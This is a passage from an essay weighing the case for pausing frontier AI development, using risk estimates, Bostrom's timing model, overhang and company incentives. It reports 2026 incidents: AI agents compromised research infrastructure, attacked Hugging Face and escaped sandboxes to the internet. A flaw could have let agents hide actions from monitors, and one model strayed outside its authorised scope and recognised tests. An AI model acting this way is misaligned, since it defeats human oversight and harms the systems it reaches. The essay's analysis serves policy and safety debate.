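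Estimates of the overall danger are informal and vary widely. Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the path they were following. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom thezvi quotes, gives about 40 per cent to an outcome around as bad as human extinction or worse, and says that his numbers change from day to day. Both are well informed, but they have no record of similar events to base their estimates on. Amodei objects to treating the danger as a fixed probability, because it depends on how people build AI. An advocate of a pause can agree, since people also choose how fast to build it.

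### Why faster safety research may not be fast enough

A pause would also give institutions time to catch up. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared governments to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree who needs a day to say hello. Amodei wrote that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Outside auditors, legislators and treaty negotiators have not sped up to match.

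Carlsmith thinks AI can speed up safety research as well, and considers automated alignment research one of the best hopes because human researchers are scarce and slow. He still thinks it matters how much time the automated researchers have, because other AIs would be making models more capable while they worked, and people would first have to make sure that the automated researchers were themselves safe.

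Safety work can fall behind even if AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, because outside review may not speed up. Suppose a company takes 180 days to produce its next model, and the safety work takes 150 days, including 30 days of review by outside experts. The company has 30 days to spare. If AI makes all of the company's research ten times faster but the reviewers work at their old speed, the next model arrives in 18 days. The safety work takes 42 days, 12 for research and 30 for review, so the company is 24 days short. The shortfall would be smaller if capability work also had slow parts, such as long training runs.

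Recursive self-improvement makes this problem urgent because it could abruptly shorten the gap between models. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted by thezvi, argues that human slowness used to automatically leave time between models for researchers to probe a new system and for everyone else to adapt. If AI took over the whole research process, he would expect each day to bring at least as much improvement as three to six months did recently. He also fitted a straight line to the intervals between releases, which predicted roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027. That extrapolation deserves little weight, because Anthropic planned to start pretraining a single model that month.

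The developers' own figures show heavy use of AI in research, but they don't show a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is self-reported, and it is a poor measure of how much faster research goes, since people still have to choose problems and judge results. In his November essay, Amodei distinguished such help from "full" self-improvement, which would need no human intervention or understanding. He wrote that AI "isn't yet capable" of this but may be in the near future. His statement that AI can't yet do this is fairly credible, because an AI company has more reason to exaggerate its models' abilities than to understate them. His co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that AI would build a successor with no human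 involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

If those odds are anywhere near right, negotiators may have little time. An agreement that took a year to reach would come many generations too late if new models were arriving every few weeks.

### How much time would a pause buy?

A pause can delay dangerous AI by much less time than the pause itself lasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of one pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days because other research continues, although he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would have a larger effect if it applied to every improved model from January 2027, delaying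 full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and come from people who favour stricter measures, but the explanation for the training delay's small effect is still convincing: a pause that lets capability research continue mostly changes the order of the work.

People also disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because he does not believe anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He wants international coordination because the United States could use its lead over China to work on safety, but that lead is much shorter than the slowdown he considers necessary. Carlsmith, whose view is in between, thinks a large coalition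 of countries that controlled computing power could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and that those first years would be the most valuable for research.

### Pausing now or at a threshold

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. After the July incident, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, said it was no longer rational for anyone at a frontier laboratory to do capabilities research, even if others continued. In August, thezvi did not agree with Irving, but was much less sure of that disagreement than two weeks earlier.

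Many more people could support a threshold than an immediate pause. Karnofsky thought so in 2023, and promoted company policies of this kind even though he personally would have paused at once. People can accept that nobody should build an AI once there is good evidence that it is too dangerous, even if they believe that the danger is distant, that developers can manage it as they go, or that staying ahead of rival countries matters more. Under a threshold, companies would also not have to give up anything they are already doing, and researchers could study stronger models, which are more like the ones they are worried about.

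The value of waiting for those stronger models is disputed. Amodei considers the 2023 models too weak to have taught researchers much, but Karnofsky thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from them. He also could not rule out that a modest increase in scale would be dangerous. Waiting gives safety researchers better models to study but reduces the margin for error.

A threshold fails if people recognise it too late. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the developers to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon with no idea where the edge is. He says slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour would not make this safe, so the driver should stop. He considers Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait much weaker than even that slowdown. If six more generations of Claude separate the start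 of rapid self-improvement from dangerous AI, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add 84 days in total.

The fog comparison is persuasive only if tests give little warning. Astra's ability to recognise tests is some evidence that they do. Astra's release is evidence of a different weakness, in companies' own commitments to pause. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded the companies that OpenAI had promised in 2025 to "halt further development" if a model reached a critical level of capability, until strong safeguards were in place. OpenAI invoked that level for Astra the same month. It paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, and then, as Rodriguez describes, released the model even though the testers could not vouch for its safety. OpenAI could reply that it had added the safeguards it promised. But the company set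 the threshold, chose the remedy and decided when it was sufficient, so outsiders could not tell whether the commitment had worked. Amodei has similarly promised to stop if he comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how he would find that out in time.

Stopping also takes time. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, and an international halt took a year to arrange once the threshold was crossed, models would by then be completing tasks eight times as long. A sensible threshold would therefore have to be well below the level that people fear. That would make the proposal more like pausing now, and it would lose some of the extra support that comes from waiting for a threshold.

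In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggest preparing for a pause without yet deciding whether to have one. They divide the employees' July statement into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the ability to slow it down is a good response. They are unsure how things will turn out, so they favour measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. This is a good answer to the problem of delay, because officials who could already verify and enforce a halt could act much sooner after a warning. It doesn't help if no warning comes, or if companies fully automate AI research before the preparations are finished.

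On the evidence so far, a threshold is the better choice if independent testers can reliably detect danger and governments are ready to act on what they find. Someone who doubts either condition has good reason to prefer an earlier pause. Carlsmith favours a series of thresholds, with a new demonstration of safety before each stage, and warns against picturing a single pause during which researchers solve the problem permanently.

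### What people would have to do with the time

Stopping the training of stronger models makes people safer by itself only if the stop is permanent. Amodei names four priorities, which NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises as better operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. Operations include the monitoring and sandboxing that failed in July. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, which might reveal a dangerous goal that is hidden in the model's behaviour. Thomas adds stronger outside auditors with plenty of practice, close study of individual incidents, and defences against engineered diseases.

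These tasks would need pauses of different lengths. Better sandboxes might take months. Training and testing a profession of independent auditors would take longer, and nobody knows how long interpretability research would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban, would use the time to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that humans can solve alignment at their present level. Carlsmith expects any method of enhancing biological brains to take more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop it, raise or treat the people, and then wait for them to do the work. A two-year pause would therefore be much more useful for Amodei's list than for that plan.

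The pause would also have to permit safety research. Automated safety work needs capable models and a lot of computing power for inference, so a complete shutdown would stop the work Carlsmith most wants time for. If the pause halted only training, companies could keep improving their algorithms and buying chips, and might advance very quickly once it ended. Karnofsky feared such a pause and was unsure whether it would be better than none. An agreement would have to move people and computing power from capability research to safety research, and let outsiders check that companies had done this.

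Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the work done during it reduces the risk from AI. Carlsmith compares each year's reduction with two dangers that continue during the delay. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent. He assumes for the sake of argument that safe superintelligence would end both dangers. To be worthwhile, a year of delay must therefore lower the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today relative to future generations.

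For example, a first year of research that cut the risk from 20 to 18 per cent would meet both standards. A second year that cut it only to 17.5 per cent would meet the standard of civilisation's survival but not that of individual lives. Carlsmith thinks research could easily meet the requirement for at least a few years, because the early work would deal with the easier problems. The same reasoning counts against pausing for as long as any risk remains. If the total risk from AI were only 1 per cent, research that removed all of it would justify a delay of about 16 months by the standard of individual lives, and ten years by the standard of civilisation's survival.

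## What speaks against a pause even if everyone joined it?

The most common objection to a pause, that rivals who refused to join would get ahead, would not apply if every developer and every state took part. But a universal pause would still hold back cures along with dangers, and people would find it hard to tell whether it had gone on too long, because nobody outside it would be building stronger AI.

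### The cost of waiting

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose stronger AI would eventually prevent a fraction *f* of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 60*f* million lives. Suppose also that the safety work done during the year lowers the chance of human extinction by *x*. On average, this saves 8.2 billion times *x* of the people now alive. The delay is worth it to them if

*x* > (60 million ÷ 8.2 billion) × *f*, or about 0.73 per cent × *f*.

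Carlsmith's comparison of yearly deaths with yearly safety gains assumes that *f* is 1 and that AI ends death altogether. If AI's benefits are smaller, a pause doesn't have to reduce risk as much to be worthwhile. In September 2026, the hosts of ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discussed how an eighteen-month pause would affect cures for cancer. Cancer causes roughly a sixth of deaths, so if AI cured every cancer and did nothing else, the pause would lead to about 15 million more deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.18 percentage points.

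New treatments would take years to test and distribute, but this hardly changes the result, because starting a year later also delays every later stage by a year. The scope of the pause matters more. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal by Hendrycks, the head of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Under such a pause, the fraction *f* would include only deaths that neither exempt tools nor existing models could prevent.

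In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed case for waiting only briefly. Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about extinction, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would raise life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97 per cent, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 would be more than 40.

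The more realistic question is when to build advanced AI. Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, and calculates how long to wait to maximize the life expectancy of people alive today.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
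| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, and if it is very fast, the risk soon falls far enough to stop waiting. The table is based on weighing the deaths that superintelligence would prevent if it arrived slightly sooner against the reduction in risk from waiting slightly longer. The two are equal when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *s*), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence and *s* is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk.

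These short waits depend a good deal on one simplification. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate, *m*₀, at 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent, because people have 40 years left on average. But the 170,000 deaths a day he cites amount to only about 0.76 per cent of the population a year. The actual rate is lower because most people die old, whereas his constant rate gives people of every age the same chance of dying. The actual rate is the relevant one for a delay of a few years, so the model overstates yearly deaths during a short wait about threefold. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, putting 0.75 per cent into his formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged.

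His other refinements change the results less. Discounting future years of life usually favours a longer wait, while expecting a better life after superintelligence favours a shorter one. With a 20 per cent starting risk that halves each year, a 3 per cent discount rate and a life twice as good afterwards together shorten the wait from 2.6 years to 1.9.

Counting future generations, which Bostrom leaves out, makes a much bigger difference. For them, delay is harmful mainly because something else might destroy civilisation first, and the yearly chance of that is far smaller than the yearly death rate. Even so, Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told critics that he considered the interests of existing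 people only one part of ethics, but one worth working out separately.

People alive today might also refuse the gamble on their own behalf. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of being killed by AI they would accept for a thousand years of life. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Replying to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but still benefits from knowing the odds.

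Delay does real harm, which counts much more against long pauses than short ones. Amodei said in September that extra care was worthwhile "so long as we use the time we gain well", according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). In the break-even formula, this means that *x* must be large enough. A pause of one or two years can easily meet that condition if the risk is 10 per cent or more and the research goes well. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* criticises a proposal for a far longer delay, in which the United States and China would agree to hold off superintelligence until 2040. To break even, that fourteen-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 10*f* percentage points. If AI would end nearly all death, only someone who put the starting risk well above 10 per cent could justify the delay by this standard.

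### Overhang

Karnofsky feared a rush of progress after a training-only pause. It would come from an overhang, a backlog of better chips and methods that developers had not yet used to train larger models.

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, or grows 16-fold in ten years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 2.3 times as much computing power after a three-year pause. If, for illustration, better methods also halved the compute needed each year, the same budget would buy the equivalent of 18 times as much computing power by the end of the pause. Developers could then put the whole gain into their next model, rather than spreading it over several generations as they would have without a pause.

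The danger is that AI capabilities could jump suddenly after a pause, even though AI would not normally be more capable on a given date than without one. Astral Codex Ten's account of the 2023 debate explains that gradual progress lets people find and fix faults in fairly simple systems before they meet stronger ones. After a sudden jump, nobody would have lived with the intermediate models or learned from their failures.

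How large the jump would be depends on what the pause stops and how it ends.

| Design | What builds up during the pause | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Only large training runs stop | Chips, better methods and money from existing models | A jump that grows with the length of the pause |
| Training, chip improvement and research on methods all stop | Little, if enforcement works | A small jump |
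| Training stops, and the limit later rises in steps | Chips and better methods | Developers use the backlog over several years |
| Several short pauses, each at a new threshold | A few months of improvements each time | A series of small jumps |

Under Hendrycks's plan (top row), the companies could keep selling inference, which makes the pause much easier for them to accept. Those sales would also give them the money and a reason to buy more chips, which they could switch to training on the day the pause ended.

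PauseAI also proposes halting relevant improvements in chips and algorithms, though it admits that software is harder to trace than hardware. Raising the compute limit in steps seems more practical. If regulators let the permitted effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency) double every six months, developers would need a little over two years to use up an 18-fold backlog, or overhang. The regulator would have to keep its powers throughout that period, when companies would be most eager to see them removed. If it did, overhang would be a good argument against ending a pause abruptly but a fairly weak one against starting it.

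### Studying models that nobody may train

In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. She thought the theorising people did before such models existed was worse than useless, because it led to dead ends that still confused the field. Daniel Filan replied that some of it had been right. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that both had a point, because the early theory was partly useful but most of its practical guesses looked outdated.

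Bostrom now relies on a similar idea and quantifies it. He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the actual system, because they can probe it directly and use it to speed up their work. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and safety work meanwhile reduces the risk by 5 per cent a year. Once the system exists, the yearly rate jumps to 70 per cent for about four months, then drops to 25 per cent for a year. From a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best policy in his model would be to build the system at once, study it for 1.3 years and launch it with a remaining risk of about 10 per cent. Keeping to the five-year schedule and then pausing for nine months would lower the risk to about 9 per cent but delay the launch by another four and a half years. Bostrom therefore advises moving quickly towards the capability and pausing before launch.

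He assumes the rates, which nobody has measured. He also treats launch as the moment of danger, although OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company was still testing an unreleased model. A finished superintelligence might escape or be stolen during the pause meant for making it safe. The case for rushing to build it depends on being able to contain it, and companies failed to contain much weaker systems in 2026.

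Safety researchers lack more than access to strong models. OpenAI has some of the strongest models, yet its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If a pause started now, researchers would still have many unsolved problems to work on in existing models.

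Researchers would eventually learn most of what they could from existing models. PauseAI would then let regulators approve certain training runs if someone could assure their safety. That condition is partly circular, because the runs would be meant to show how a stronger model behaves. A workable exemption would probably allow small steps beyond the frontier in isolated facilities, and forbid developers to sell the results or use them in capability research. This would preserve most of the benefit of studying new models, but it would create a loophole that inspectors would have to watch.

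### A pause that nobody ends

Temporary bans sometimes become permanent. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to above-ground nuclear tests and several kinds of genetic engineering as examples. He added that regulators can also stop an activity without formally banning it, as they did for decades with the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's government announced a three-month moratorium on plans to keep old reactors running, and the country later closed them all.

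An AI pause could be extended again and again for several reasons. Nobody can prove that a new model is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions, so officials could always find grounds for another extension. The longer they waited, the larger the overhang would be, and the more dangerous it would seem to lift the ban. People who feared for their jobs might defend the ban regardless of safety. Bostrom adds that those in charge could decide each year that one more year was sensible. If healthy people always made the decision, they might prefer to wait even though the old and sick might not live long enough to benefit.

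Other moratoria have ended. Biologists who halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 resumed them within about two years, and in 2017 the US government lifted a three-year halt on funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous. The recombinant DNA case is more encouraging because the researchers agreed on what safe practice required, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. Developers of frontier AI have no equivalent rules that most experts would accept as sufficient.

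PauseAI answers the objection that a pause could become permanent by promising to state clearly when development may resume. But it would allow this only once it is possible to build provably safe AI, and it wants a good enough consensus that people know how to align AI, no matter how powerful it is. These conditions may never be met, so they make a permanent ban more likely even if PauseAI states them clearly.

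The Astral Codex Ten blogger expected any ban to fail eventually, once ordinary laptops were powerful enough to develop advanced AI. When he entered the most drastic restrictions possible into a forecasting tool that predicted a technological singularity in 2040, the date moved only to 2070. He still worried that a ban could last, since few people a century ago would have believed that California could effectively ban new houses. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but thought that without AI, human extinction or severe decline within a hundred years was more likely than not. These are guesses, but they show how someone very worried about AI can still regard a permanent ban as the worse outcome.

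The best safeguard against a pause that lasts too long is a fixed end date that legislators can extend only by voting again, ideally after an independent body has reported on progress. The pause then ends by default, and those who want to continue it have to make their case each time. But a deadlocked legislature would let the pause lapse even if the danger had grown. No rule can prevent both ending a pause too early and keeping it too long, so the choice depends on which error is worse. Someone who expects unsafe AI to cause extinction will accept a greater chance of a pause that lasts too long.

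### Surveillance and concentrated power

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, said that enforcing an indefinite pause on the largest training runs would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", Constantin reports. He was answering Hendrycks, who had called for such a pause on a panel at the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November 2026. Hendrycks said he had favoured narrow technical rules until companies spent years blocking them, and that "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary.

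Whether Hodak is right depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. The 25,000 chips used to train GPT-4 would be hard to hide. But if better methods halved the compute needed every year, about 25 such chips would be enough after ten years, or two if chips had also become 16 times more powerful. Inspectors could at first enforce the ban by visiting large data centres. A decade later, they would have to know what people were doing with equipment that fits under a desk, or police research itself to keep the methods from improving.

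The people who run the controls would also gain power. Bostrom lists a gradual shift towards totalitarian government among the ways a pause could go wrong. He also warns that exemptions for national security would move advanced AI from companies into the military, where there is less transparency and more interest in destructive uses. A tightly enforced global agreement would make some of this worse, because people who thought the authorities were abusing their powers would have no other jurisdiction to work in.

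In the 2023 debate, David Manheim replied that most treaties do some good without working perfectly, and that none so far has led to global tyranny. Astral Codex Ten goes further and calls the worry about world dictatorship silly. It argues that voters who dislike AI might support controls on data centres but would turn against a ban once it interfered with their laptops, so a long pause is much more likely to collapse than to become a police state. That is plausible for democracies, though the risk of collapse is itself a problem for Hendrycks's proposal, which has no end date. The argument is less plausible for governments that already monitor their citizens closely and would welcome another reason to do so.

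Power would not stay dispersed without a pause either. Quintin Pope, who also took part in the debate, saw centralisation as the biggest threat from AI, because a ruler or company can replace reluctant people with obedient machines. For a pause of a few years, controls on large data centres look like the smaller danger, but Hodak's objection becomes strong if the pause has to last for decades.

### Protection for the companies that are ahead

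A training pause could be profitable for the leading companies. They would save the cost of training new models while continuing to sell their existing ones, and no newcomer could overtake them with a better model. If they arranged the pause among themselves, it would look much like a cartel agreeing not to improve its products.

In The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, welcomes a slowdown but suspects that Amodei's proposals may be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation. She also thinks that a standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, would give the companies too much influence over its finances and operation. She argues that companies that profit from AI should not alone decide how much risk society accepts. Her criticism goes further than Sacks's 2025 accusation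 of regulatory capture, because companies can capture a regulator by designing it as well as by lobbying it.

Some evidence counts against a purely commercial motive. Outsiders made most of the early calls for a pause, and Hendrycks blames the companies for opposing regulation. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its flotation until 2027 because of safety concerns, according to WYSO. That was a costly step if he was sincere, though companies delay flotations for many reasons. Alarm is also common outside the companies. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reports an MIT survey in which 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe before 2030 above 10 per cent in 18 of 24 categories of risk. The survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so it is weak evidence about extinction.

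Ramos thinks a pause called by the government would dispel the suspicion and give public bodies time to recruit people who could assess frontier models. The terms could also let weaker companies catch up with the leader, so that several companies sold equally capable models and competed on price. But catching up would require more training and would give more companies frontier models. Established companies would also still bear the costs of regulation more easily than newer ones. These problems are familiar in regulated industries, and are a better reason to keep the companies from writing the rules than to reject a pause.

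### How far careful design can meet these objections

Careful design can do the most about overhang, the jump in capabilities that could follow a pause, because regulators can raise the limits in steps. It can do slightly less about protection for incumbents, although a government can set the terms itself and let competitors catch up. Researchers' need for frontier models is harder to address, because they would have useful work for only a year or two before depending on exemptions that developers might abuse. Surveillance is harder again to limit, since modest controls are enough only while training needs a large data centre. The risk that a pause becomes permanent is even harder to reduce, because any rule that makes a pause easier to end also makes it easier to end too soon. Design can do the least about delayed benefits. Exemptions for medical AI would reduce the loss, but supporters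 of a pause have to accept the rest in exchange for lower risk.

Some remedies for the drawbacks of a pause would create other problems. Halting research on algorithms would shrink the overhang, but it would require far more intrusive enforcement and might stop safety research too. Exempting medical models would save lives, but it would also tempt companies to describe general models as medical ones.

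A pause would avoid the worst of these problems if it covered only the largest general training runs, lasted one to three years, required a vote to extend, and was followed by limits that rose in steps. But a pause that short wouldn't be enough for someone who thinks, as Lifland does, that making superintelligence safe would take many years. A longer pause would mean closer surveillance, more deaths that AI might have prevented, and a greater chance that the pause would never end.

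## Why do companies say they cannot stop alone?

Executives who want the industry to slow down usually say their company cannot do it alone. They argue that customers would leave, that a less careful company would take the lead, and that dangerous AI would arrive at almost the same time anyway.

AI companies understandably fear losing customers, since a business can switch fairly quickly from one company's model to another's. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is little help in estimating the loss. When Anthropic announced its six-week training delay on 30 November, its shares rose about 7 per cent. Index funds had to buy the shares that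 day for unrelated reasons, but there is still no sign that investors expected the delay to be expensive.

The worry about careless rivals is built into Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, he asks people who joined because of it to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best when Anthropic leads the field, and admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks the influence is not worth the speedup if the practices that spread are still far too weak, and notes that by Amodei's own account a company in second place can spread them too. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, whom Willison (2026) quotes, gives a different reason to keep training smarter models: people will need them to defend against other AI. He adds that this must not become an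 excuse for recklessness.

A careful company's lead matters only if alignment is hard but solvable in time, so that extra effort decides the outcome. If alignment is easy, a careless company in the lead would probably solve it too, because no company wants to lose control of its own AI. If it is too hard for anyone to solve in time, even a careful company will fail.

### How much would one company's pause delay the frontier?

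Suppose the leading company is *g* months ahead of its nearest rival, both advance at the same pace, and the leader stops for *p* months. If *p* is less than *g*, the leader resumes while still ahead, and the pause delays the frontier by *p* months. If *p* is greater than *g*, the rival catches up after *g* months and continues from there, so the delay is only *g* months. A company that is not in the lead does not delay the frontier by stopping.

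Amodei says the leading US companies are only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If he is right, a pause by the leader alone would delay the frontier by a few months at most, even if the pause lasted for years. If every American developer paused and Chinese developers continued, the delay would be at most six to 12 months.

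Amodei has an interest in these numbers, but benchmark scores give a similar picture. Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into one index, scored both Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 in early September 2026. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) gives a score of 46.3 for the Chinese company's best model, which was ahead of the other leading models with published weights. Nobody can reliably convert the roughly 12-point gap between that model and Opus 5.5 into months. Open models set a minimum level of available capability, though, because no company can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

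The companies' third argument is therefore mostly right about the direct effect. The simple model may somewhat understate the delay, since followers copy the leader's methods and would lose that help. It may also overstate the delay, because researchers and customers who left the paused company would help its rivals move faster.

It also leaves out persuasion, which supporters of a lone pause rely on most. Under the proposal people debated in the summer of 2026, Anthropic would stop capability research for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this and ask its rivals to join. Supporters expected this to put heavy pressure on OpenAI and Google, and saw little risk that anyone else would catch up in three months. They also cited Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at hacking, which had alarmed governments partly because the company chose not to release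 it. Opponents replied that Anthropic could do this only once and that its rivals probably wouldn't follow. They thought Mythos had been persuasive because the danger was specific and partly fixable. A halt over a vaguer fear might convince nobody, they argued, if Anthropic then restarted with little to show for it. They wanted Anthropic to keep its market share and influence to use when more researchers elsewhere shared its concerns.

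### What happened when companies held back

OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn partly tested these predictions. On 20 July, the company shut down a service used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with restrictions. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. Frontier models in the research clusters could not run code or use internet-connected tools until staff had cleared each kind of work. The largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI published this account on 18 August.

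Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the pause. The computing power "moved rather than stopped", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size and presumably less than the lost research time was worth.

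Outsiders had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the pause, and its closest rival, Anthropic, did not join. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic replied that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. This is in tension with its reply to OpenAI. Anthropic also chose which environments counted as higher-risk, so outsiders could not easily judge how much work had stopped.

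OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September and lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed both reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October. The pause was therefore broader than August's, since halting internal inference also stops staff from using the best models to build their successors. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes. Some reached the live internet, and the company then fixed the flaws they had used.

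OpenAI decided for itself that the repairs were good enough to resume training. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that neither organisation had verified OpenAI's fixes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

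OpenAI also held back a finished model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The report gave no new release date. Outsiders can see that a model is not on sale, but not whether the company's staff are using it.

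Anthropic had made a similar sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held Mythos back from February to June. Amodei later estimated that Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so. Customers lost access to the model during that time, but Anthropic kept developing its successors.

Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January, its first measure to postpone a new base model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no safety incident had prompted it. The company moved more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

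Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In it, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month, so the delay is probably real. But investors could not tell from it how much other capability research continued.

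Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capability research is even harder to check, because alignment and security work are exempt and many tasks serve both exempt and restricted research. For example, a better tool for finding bugs in training code would help safety and capability researchers equally. An outside evaluator could judge such cases, but according to Tech Trenches, Amodei does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log. OpenAI called for shared standards the same day but did not announce a wait.

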